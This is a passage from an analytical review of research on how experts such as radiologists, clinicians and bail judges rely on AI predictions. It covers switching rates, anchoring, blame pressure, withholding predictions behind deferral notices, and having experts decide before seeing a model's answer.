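This expert switches to the model's answer in four of every ten disagreements, whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose the model is right on 300 of 400 deferred films. On her own, she would have misread 45 of those 300, and switching corrects 18 of them. She would have read 70 of the other 100 correctly, and switching makes 28 of those wrong. Seeing the predictions therefore leaves her with ten fewer correct answers.

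The break-even point, w/(1 − u + w), does not depend on the switch rate. If she switched half as often, she would lose half as much. A general warning to trust the model less can therefore reduce the harm from the display, but it cannot make the display beneficial.

To benefit, she has to switch more often when the model is right. Write s₁ for her switch rate when it is right and s₂ for her switch rate when it is wrong. Showing the prediction helps if

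$$p\,s_1\,(1-u) \;>\; (1-p)\,s_2\,w$$

On the 400 films, s₁ must be at least 1.56 times s₂. If she adopts 40% of the wrong answers she disagrees with, she must adopt more than 62% of the right ones. The camera-trap participants fell far short of this ratio, since they switched in about one disagreement in six whether the model was right or wrong.

When an expert and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The expert can therefore switch to the model's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong if she knows either when the model is reliable or when she herself isn't.

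### Estimating switches that nobody records

When an expert sees the model's prediction from the start, the log contains only her final answer. If that answer matches the model's, she may have switched to it or agreed with it all along.

A latent-reliance model estimates the hidden switches. It uses answers given without advice to estimate each person's ability and each case's difficulty, which together give the probability θ that this person would have been right on this case unaided. With advice, her chance of being right is

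$$\theta+(1-\theta)\,s \ \text{ if the model is right},\qquad \theta\,(1-s)\ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

If a radiologist would be expected to get 85% of some films right unaided and gets 91% right when she sees correct predictions, she has switched to the model's answer on 6 of every 15 films she would have got wrong, so her switching rate s is 0.4. With enough data, researchers can estimate a separate switching rate for each combination of her confidence and the model's.

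Cognitive scientists developed this method with crowd workers who sorted distorted photographs into categories. The switching they inferred resembled the switching they observed directly in a second group, who answered before seeing the advice. The participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task, and people don't always over-rely on advice in such tasks. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers found no automation bias.

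The method assumes that the expert forms her own answer and that the display affects only whether she keeps it. That may be wrong for some experts. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study looked less at cancers that the AI had missed, so some of them may never have reached the right answer on their own. Their errors would still raise the estimated switch rate, even though they had not switched.

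### Confidence on both sides

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, looked for the theory that best explained when people accept an AI's recommendation. Participants judged the risk of loans with help from an AI that gave a yes-or-no answer and its confidence. They gained a point for a correct decision, lost β points for a wrong one, and got no feedback during the task.

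Each candidate theory has two parts. One describes how a person values accepting and rejecting the recommendation, and the other turns those values into a probability of accepting. In the simplest version, she takes the AI's confidence c at face value, so accepting is worth

$$(1+\beta)\,c-\beta$$

and rejecting is worth 1 − (1 + β)c. Accepting is better whenever c is above one half. But an AI that picks the likelier of two answers always has a confidence of at least one half, so someone with no opinion of her own should never reject its answer, however high the stakes.

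The best-fitting theories added two assumptions, the first being that people distort the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues model this by multiplying its log-odds by a constant k, the same kind of weighting that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for radiologists. If k is 0.5, a stated 90% feels like 75%.

Second, people bring in their own judgement. Suppose a participant thinks the AI's answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the AI's confidence is 80%. Averaging the two gives 55%, averaging their log-odds gives 57%, and multiplying their odds as if the two judgements were independent gives 63%. The three results are always on the same side of 50%, so under each rule the more confident party's view normally prevails. The rules differ in how strongly the participant ends up favouring one answer, and so in how often she accepts the AI's.

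When the stakes were higher, participants trusted the AI less and themselves more. The simple version doesn't predict this, because its cut-off stays at one half for any β. Wang and colleagues ranked the theories on data from their own experiment, so the top-ranked theory is the best of that set but may not fit loan officers' decisions. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) presents a later framework that covers several kinds of assistance, including delayed recommendations. It predicts people's decisions well even with little training data, which is useful to a designer who has only a short log to work from.

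Paying attention to the model's confidence helps the expert, though perhaps less than one would hope. In a variant of the 400-film example, the model's confidence is 90% on half the films and 60% on the rest, and it is right exactly that often. When the radiologist disagrees with the model, she now adopts its answer 60% of the time if it is confident and 20% if it is not. If her unaided accuracies are the same in both halves, switching corrects 19.8 answers on average and spoils 19.6. Being three times as willing to follow a confident prediction therefore only brings her back to about the accuracy she would have had without the display.

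### Time to move away from the anchor

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report the student-prediction experiments that Collins criticised. They tested whether extra time weakens anchoring. They started from the theory that adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, so people stop once they reach a plausible answer.

They write the decision-maker's odds as a product of three ratios, each raised to a power:

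$$\text{odds}=(\text{evidence in the case})^{\alpha}\times(\text{evidence from the AI})^{\beta}\times(\text{prior odds})^{\gamma}$$

Here β is a weight, unrelated to the penalty in the loan experiment. For a Bayesian, all three exponents equal 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is above 1, and more time should lower it. Rastogi and colleagues used the share of answers that agreed with the AI as a proxy for β, which they did not estimate.

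In the first experiment, 47 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of the students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Workers rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other students, where the predictions were mostly right, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had. Extra time thus seemed to make workers less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong, without changing how often they switched otherwise.

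More time may instead have made the workers better at judging students. Nobody in this experiment worked without the AI, so their unaided accuracy was not measured. If it had risen from 60% to 84% on those eight students, a constant switch rate of 0.2 would produce the same two figures. That is a large rise for 15 seconds, but a smaller one could explain part of the result.

The second experiment had 479 workers, including a group without AI. In one group, workers had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On students where the AI had low confidence and was wrong, unaided workers were right 61.8% of the time. Workers with the same 25 seconds and the AI's prediction were right 37.5% of the time, which implies a switch rate of about 0.39. Another group was also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high. They were right 43.8% of the time, which implies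 a switch rate of about 0.29. Knowing the AI's confidence helped, but their accuracy was still 18 percentage points below that of unaided workers.

Across all the students, every group scored between 61.0% and 61.9%, and the unaided workers scored 61.9%. A constant switch rate predicts nearly the same result. The AI was right 60% of the time, about as often as the workers, so even frequent switching could lower average accuracy by less than a point.

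When the AI's confidence about a student was high, workers who had only 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Under the theory, the workers with only 10 seconds should have agreed more. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people learned to distrust the AI because they were given long times only when its confidence was low. Their equation does not account for this kind of learning. The participants were not experts in assessing students, though they had 15 training examples.

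### Learning from the model's mistakes

If people's trust in a model changes as they use it, a switch rate measured in the first week may no longer hold by the tenth. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) treat trust as a hidden state that changes with experience and determines whether the person relies on the AI. On data from experiments with people, their model predicted reliance better than the alternatives they compared it with.

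In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied how people learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful information was the AI's confidence.

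The AI was right half the time in every group. For some of the 200 participants its confidence was systematically too high or too low, and for one group it was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy in the first and last ten trials was as follows:

| AI's confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
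| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with two quantities, baseline trust b and sensitivity to confidence k:

$$\log(\text{odds the person gives the AI})=b+k\,\log(\text{odds of the stated confidence})$$

After each trial, the person compares the probability she gave the AI of being right with what happened, and adjusts b and k in proportion to the error. Participants began by trusting the AI somewhat too much, treating a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%.

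Suppose that b and k both start at 0.6 and the AI's stated confidence is 90%. The expert believes there is an 87% chance that the AI is right, but it turns out to be wrong. With the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident AI, b falls to about 0.20 and k to 0.50. The next time the AI's stated confidence is 90%, she believes there is a 79% chance that it is right.

The fitted equations matched 75% of participants' decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Steyvers report no test on new participants, and they did not study experts. Learning was also easier in their task than in most expert work, because participants always got immediate feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a film showed cancer, and often never finds out. But she can examine the film herself, while these participants had no evidence of their own to help them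 catch the AI's mistakes.

Not everyone learned, and failure was most common in the reversed group, where 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) allows for such differences by sorting decision-makers into types instead of modelling one average person. Its method predicts behaviour better than the baseline methods.

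An average switch rate of 0.4 could mean that every radiologist switches in 40% of disagreements, or that 40% of radiologists always switch and the rest never do. On the 400 films, the group loses 2.5 points in both cases. But in the second case, the display has no effect on the 60% who never switch and lowers the others from about 81% to 75%, so hiding it from only those others would remove all the harm.

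### When contradicting the model costs more

In the models so far, the expert switches because the prediction changes what she believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose that a recommendation can also change how bad an error is for her. A doctor who misses pneumonia after the model recommended treatment may face harder questions than one who misses it without a model.

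Let A be the cost of treating a patient who doesn't have pneumonia and B the cost of missing one who does. The doctor should treat when the probability of pneumonia is above A/(A + B). If missing it against the model's advice costs her an extra D, she will treat when the probability is above

$$\frac{A}{A+B+D}$$

With A = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 20%. If the extra penalty D is 5, the threshold drops to 10%. A doctor who estimates a 15% probability of pneumonia now prescribes antibiotics, even though the penalty has not changed that estimate.

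McLaughlin and Spiess give an institutional and a psychological reason why D might exist. The institutional reason is that a bad outcome attracts more scrutiny if the decision-maker went against a recommendation, and doctors worry about malpractice suits. The hotline workers' need for a supervisor's approval is a pressure of this kind, and so is the legal worry that two radiologists described in Kim and colleagues' study. This pressure is probably lopsided, since a doctor who orders an unnecessary test rarely has to answer for it. The psychological reason is that people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they may use the recommended action as the reference point for measuring a loss.

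In this theory, raising D makes the expert follow the recommendation more and makes outcomes worse or leaves them unchanged. In some settings, any recommendation does more harm than giving none. An expert who is certain of the answer is unaffected, because she expects no error and therefore no penalty. The pressure to follow the recommendation tends to matter most in cases where errors are likely whatever she does, and a deferral system sends her many such cases.

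Telling a doctor how accurate the model is does not reduce her fear of blame, so this problem needs different remedies from mistaken beliefs. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest reducing how often the model makes the recommendation she is afraid to contradict, or adding a "don't know" output that carries no penalty. They prove that with such an output, some policy does at least as well as the better of the human alone and the machine alone. They also show that hiding intermediate risk scores can improve the decisions of someone under this pressure.

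McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory but did not fit it to data. The best evidence for it comes from professionals. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already received a risk score for each defendant. In June 2011, judges also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail if the score was below a cut-off. The predictions stayed the same, so if judges respond only to information about risk, the recommendation should have made no difference.

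Albright compared cases below the cut-off with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation, before and after the change. She found that the recommendation increased decisions not to require money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. For cases close to the cut-off, the March 2024 version of the paper also gives an increase of about 50%, but the abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, gives 30% to 40%.

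Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame from judges to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because the recommendation lowers the penalty for errors made by judges who follow it as well as raising the penalty for those who don't. The data fit this explanation but can't rule out others. Judges also learned from the recommendation which risks the legislature considered acceptable, and it may have drawn attention to a score that some of them had been ignoring.

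It also doesn't follow that judges should override the algorithm more often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. Pressure to agree with a model does little harm to people whose disagreements with it contain no useful information. But on deferred cases, where the expert should know better than the model, the same pressure would suppress the judgement that deferral is meant to obtain.

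## What experts do when the prediction is withheld

If seeing a prediction can suppress the expert's judgement on deferred cases, one remedy is to hide it. The system estimates how likely each prediction is to mislead, shows the safe ones and replaces the rest with a deferral notice. Researchers usually also apply the fixed-expert assumption when the expert sees no prediction.

### Hiding predictions in simulation

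Early evidence for this remedy came from calculations that assumed it would work. In a Chinese study of knee injuries, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It also led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 132 of the 8,000 aided readings, which accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

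The researchers found a range of AI outputs that were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in that range would prevent 41.7% of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician. Because no clinician worked with only some diagnoses hidden, they calculated this figure by replacing each clinician's aided answer in that range with the answer the same clinician had given without AI.

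Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, point out that this earlier work did not assess how suppression affects the overall performance of clinicians and AI together. They simulated this effect with emergency-department records from two American hospitals. A second model, the auditor, flagged predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the system hid them. The simulated clinicians were programmed to accept every warning about some groups, such as elderly patients, and 20% of the warnings about everyone else, but never to accept a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

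When the model was better than the clinicians, simulated clinicians who were shown only some of its predictions did better than clinicians alone. But in the simulation, a clinician who sees no prediction always makes the decision in the hospital's records, so hiding a prediction can't itself change what she does. Brown and colleagues write that hospitals would need more research on clinicians' trust and thinking before hiding predictions from them.

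### The respiratory-failure experiment

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states, mostly hospital doctors, with some nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The paper has also appeared as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, and the figures here come from its 2026 revision.

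The 45 written cases described real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the correct diagnoses.

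A working model made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each patient, and 75% of them were right. Jabbour and colleagues knew the diagnoses, so they picked out 28 predictions by hand instead of building a system to find the bad ones. Only about 11% of those 28 were right. The researchers included these few correct predictions because no real system would pick out only wrong ones. Of the other 107 predictions, 91% were right.

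Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the tool showed all its predictions. For the other 134, whenever one of the 28 predictions came up, the tool withheld it and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. It still showed its scores for the patient's other conditions. Before starting, these 134 clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the tool had predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

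The table gives treatment decisions on the 28 selected conditions only, with 95% confidence intervals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)* | 55% (40–69) |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)* | 41% (19–68) |
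| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)* | 42% (31–53)* |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Of every 100 patients who had one of these conditions, clinicians left 31 untreated for it when there was no AI and 42 when the tool showed that it was deferring. A designer who relied on labels from unaided clinicians would have expected 31 when the tool deferred.

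Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, recovering 5 of the 12 points lost. The remaining 7-point difference from the cases without AI was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a real loss of that size, so they don't establish a full recovery. The researchers tested each AI condition only against the cases without AI, so they report no test of whether 55% is better than 50%.

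The three rows are also slightly inconsistent, since error rates of 41% and 42% imply an accuracy of about 58%, not 55%. This is probably because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each row. The true recovery may be somewhat larger than the first row indicates.

### How firm the rise in missed treatments is

The results for diagnosis are more reassuring. Diagnostic accuracy on the same 28 conditions was 63% without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with the predictions withheld, but this could be due to chance. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy. The rise in missed treatments is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and it is one of a dozen comparisons with the cases without AI.

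The order of the cases is a more serious problem. The three cases without AI always came first, so any habit that clinicians developed during the survey would look like an effect of the AI. For instance, if clinicians became more reluctant to treat as they went on, missed treatments would rise in both groups, and missed treatments did rise by almost the same amount in each. On the other 107 conditions, missed treatments fell slightly, from 15% to 13% in one group and 11% in the other. That is weak evidence against a general reluctance to treat, but the clinicians saw mostly correct predictions for those conditions, which could have hidden it.

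The comparison between the two groups does not have this problem, because the clinicians who saw the predictions were chosen at random. It supports the finding that withholding misleading predictions reduces unnecessary treatment, but it cannot show that the deferral notice caused clinicians to miss treatments they would otherwise have given.

After collecting the data, the researchers also found a fault in how the survey selected the cases without AI. Some participants had judged a patient without AI and later saw the same patient again with it. Anyone who remembered their first answer might have repeated it, which would have made the AI's effect look smaller. The researchers reran the analysis without the repeat cases, and the results did not change. They had also removed 13 people who finished unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to verify their medical training.

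### Reading silence as a negative finding

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the deferral notice to mean that the patient did not have the condition. They would then have treated less often, which would explain why missed treatments rose and unnecessary ones did not. The extra missed treatments would then be errors of omission. All the participants had correctly answered a question about what a deferral meant, but they answered it only once, before the cases, and may not have kept the meaning in mind while reading them.

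A deferral notice can be real evidence about the patient, and Bayes' rule shows in which direction it points:

$$\text{odds after the notice}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{notice}\mid\text{condition present})}{P(\text{notice}\mid\text{condition absent})}$$

The notice is uninformative about the diagnosis only if the system defers equally often on patients with and without the condition. In this experiment it did not. Always giving the most common answer would have been correct for 68% of the 135 diagnoses. Assuming that answer was "absent", about 43 of the conditions were present and 92 were absent. The 28 conditions on which the system deferred were split almost evenly, so it deferred on roughly 14 of the 43 present conditions (33%) and 14 of the 92 absent ones (15%). A notice therefore about doubled the odds that the patient had the condition, and clinicians who read it as a negative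 finding misinterpreted it.

They could not have known this, and the exact numbers depend on which predictions the researchers picked. But the same thing should often happen in a system that defers when its model is uncertain. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a well-calibrated model withholds any probability between 30% and 70%. Among patients whose prediction it withholds, at least 30% will have the condition, which is at least three times the usual rate. The model's uncertainty means that a patient is more likely than usual to have an uncommon disease, but it would mean that they are less likely than usual to have a condition that most patients have.

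Telling clinicians that a deferral means "no opinion" is not quite accurate. A hospital could instead tell them how often patients with a deferral notice turned out to have the condition, though Jabbour and colleagues tested only one deferral message.

### Attention to the conditions still on the screen

The second proposed explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and give less thought to pneumonia, even though a patient can have both.

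A better explanation of the notice should help if clinicians misunderstand it. But if the visible scores are drawing their attention away, the tool might have to hide all three scores whenever it withholds one, or ask for a judgement on the deferred condition first. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it had no group that saw the notice alone and none that saw the other two scores without the notice.

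A third suggestion is that the notice made clinicians think harder, which led to more mistakes. They rated cases as slightly more difficult when the tool deferred, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 with all predictions shown. The researchers cite work in which clinicians made more diagnostic errors when they reasoned slowly and analytically. I find this the least convincing of the three suggestions. The difference in ratings is very small, and harder thinking doesn't explain why the extra mistakes were nearly all missed treatments.

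### Why a deferral notice helped with photographs

In the camera-trap experiment, telling people that the model had deferred to them, without showing its prediction, raised their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues suspected that the notice made people concentrate harder.

The tasks differ in whether participants can see other predictions when one is withheld. A participant judging whether a photograph contains an animal has only one question to answer, so when the system withholds its prediction, there are no others to see. The clinicians had three questions and usually saw scores for at least one of them. If availability bias caused the missed treatments, it could not have arisen with the photographs.

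Expertise may also explain some of the difference. Lay people paid a flat fee may look at a photograph only briefly unless they are warned that it is difficult, so a notice can improve their work just by slowing them down. Clinicians who already read each case carefully have less to gain. But the notice also helped the two wildlife experts, which is weak evidence that expertise doesn't explain the whole difference.

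Bondi and colleagues report how often participants were right, but not whether the notice made them miss more animals or report more that weren't there. Half the photographs contained animals, so a shift towards answering "no animal" would have increased misses and reduced false reports, with little effect on overall accuracy. The researchers who studied clinicians found a similar shift only when they separated missed treatments from unnecessary ones. The camera-trap design was stronger in another respect, since each participant saw photographs with and without a notice throughout the survey.

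### Differences between clinicians

The study was too small to test differences between groups of clinicians, so the researchers treat comparisons between them as exploratory. Missed treatments rose by similar amounts among physicians (from 32% without AI to 43% with predictions withheld) and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (from 31% to 41%). Showing the misleading predictions seemed to harm the nurse practitioners and physician assistants more, cutting their treatment accuracy by 18 points compared with 10 for physicians.

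Clinicians who had used a clinical decision-support tool in practice missed 35% of treatments without AI and 37% when predictions were withheld. Those who had never used one missed 30% and 43%. If familiarity explains the difference, the problem might shrink as clinicians get used to tools that sometimes withhold predictions. The researchers recommend formal training, which might speed this up. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the intervals for the two groups overlap heavily.

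### Whether withholding is still worthwhile

The 28 selected conditions were about a fifth of the total. On the other 107, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when the tool showed every prediction and 83% when it withheld the misleading ones. Both increases were significant, so withholding predictions on some conditions did not stop clinicians from using the tool's advice on others.

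Weighting the two sets of conditions by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the misleading predictions withheld. By the same rough method, clinicians missed 20% to 22% of treatments in all three settings, because the AI's correct predictions helped them miss fewer on the other conditions. On these figures, a hospital that already uses the tool would do better to withhold the misleading predictions. Patients with a condition on which the tool defers would be worse off, but this would not be visible in the overall figures.

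This is close to the best case for withholding, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system has to guess which predictions will mislead, so more of the ones it hides will be correct. Once the share of correct ones reaches the break-even point, withholding no longer prevents a loss, but clinicians might still read the deferral notice as a negative finding. If the 7-point drop from clinicians' accuracy without AI to their accuracy after a deferral notice is real, hiding predictions near the break-even point would do more harm than showing them.

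## Having the expert decide before seeing the prediction

Hiding a prediction removes any help it would have given, and the deferral notice that replaces it can also mislead the expert. Another remedy is to show the prediction only after the expert has recorded her own answer. For example, a radiologist reads the film and enters a diagnosis, which the system saves before displaying the model's prediction. She then keeps or changes her diagnosis, and the system saves her final answer.

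The hospital then has both h₀(x) and h₁(x) for the same radiologist and the same film, so it can keep its record of unaided decisions up to date while the model is in use and count switches instead of inferring them. In the earlier example of 400 deferred films, she would have misread 45 of the 300 that the model got right and correctly read 70 of the 100 that it got wrong. If the hospital counts 18 switches among the 45 and 7 among the 70, her switch rates are 40% and 10%, and seeing the predictions gave her a net gain of 11 correct answers.

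The record has two weaknesses. Some people change their minds on a second look even without a prediction, so a designer should take a random sample of cases and ask for a second look at them with no prediction. A radiologist who knows a prediction is coming may also take less care over her first answer, which would then understate how well she does alone.

The procedure also has drawbacks, since it adds a step and can anchor the expert on her first answer. People find it hard to reverse a decision, partly because they don't like to waste the effort they put into it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that people also tend to regret reversing a decision more than sticking with it, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

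An expert who decides before seeing the model's prediction may anchor on her own answer. If this only makes her switch to the model's answer less often, whether the model is right or wrong, it reduces the harm from seeing the prediction where the model is weaker than she is, and reduces the benefit where the model is stronger. The model should be weaker than she is on deferred cases.

### Making people think before they accept advice

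In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which aim to interrupt quick, habitual acceptance of advice. In one of them, people decided before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

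In one forcing design, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people and pooled the results by type of design:

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
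|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people using them still did much worse there than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs must have reduced accuracy on the questions the AI got right. The figures imply a drop from about 72% to 67%.

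Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. By the same reasoning as the earlier break-even formula, forcing improves overall accuracy if the AI is right less than roughly 80% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, close enough to break-even to explain why overall accuracy barely changed.

These results are only indirect evidence for deciding first, because they combine three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but each participant saw only two of the experiment's conditions, so comparisons between individual designs were weaker than the pooled comparison.

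The researchers also compared participants above and below the median on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. However, both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier measure of finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

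Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the designs that showed the AI's prediction immediately. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly. The drop in trust and liking was significant among people high in need for cognition, the group that seemed to benefit most. Across designs, people did best on cases the AI got wrong when using the systems they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose software based on users' preferences could easily choose the version that misled them most.

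### Who goes first in image reading

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters when experts see an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs a pet healthcare business, checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings each. The AI produced a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The researchers took the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the correct answer.

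| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of X-rays | 17% of X-rays |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

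Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who decided before seeing the model's prediction revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers. They switched in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the model. The researchers don't report how many of the revisions were improvements.

The AI was right on 94% of all findings and more accurate than either group, so ignoring it led to more errors. On the findings with the clearest answers, deciding first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. Deciding first would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time. This threshold is very rough because the study had only 19 radiologists. Still, it suggests that deciding first could be worse for ordinary cases but better for deferred cases in the same hospital.

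Radiologists anchored less on the AI where a mistake would matter more. For findings that needed immediate care, they reported 67% of the AI's flags when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they saw them later. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder for dangerous conditions.

Deciding first did not take longer, but the radiologists felt it did. Those who decided first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for helping them work faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged (6% of such findings, compared with 11%). Disagreement with the AI can warn that a case needs another look, and those who decided first seem to have heeded that warning less.

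### Who goes first in diagnosis

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the two orders. In the trial, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group answered with ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the AI, which replied with its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. The trial later appeared in a journal as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

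Physicians scored 75% before consulting the AI, 82% when they consulted it after making their own assessment, and 85% when they consulted it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so these physicians had good reason to follow it.

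They were also much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After the AI-second group saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The format may explain part of the difference, since a written comparison of the two opinions, unlike a red triangle beside a finding, gives a physician reasons to reconsider. The trial also required every physician to revise or confirm each answer after reading the comparison.

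The AI-second group took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group took 631, but the difference was not significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant.

If the AI is given the physician's answer, its opinion may lean towards hers, and she may take their agreement as independent confirmation even though her answer influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A designer can avoid this problem by generating the model's answer from the case alone and storing it until the physician has decided. An image classifier that never receives her answer doesn't have this problem.

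### Whether order effects are consistent

The effect on reliance is fairly consistent. In both experiments that measured reliance directly, people followed the AI less when they decided first or when another forcing design slowed them down. Everett and colleagues' results for diagnosis and next steps fit the same pattern. Results from earlier experiments with lay people were less clear. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which deciding first slightly improved predictions and another, also led by Fogliato, that found no effect of order.

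The effect of deciding first on accuracy varies because it depends on how good the AI is compared with the expert. In the dog X-ray and written-case experiments, the AI outperformed the experts, and the groups that saw its prediction first did slightly better. None of these experiments used deferred cases, where the model should be weaker than the expert. Based on the break-even calculations, I expect deciding first to do better on those cases.

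### How often people switch to right and wrong advice

Three recent studies had every participant decide before seeing the prediction. They show how people revise an answer they have already given, but they can't show what difference the order makes.

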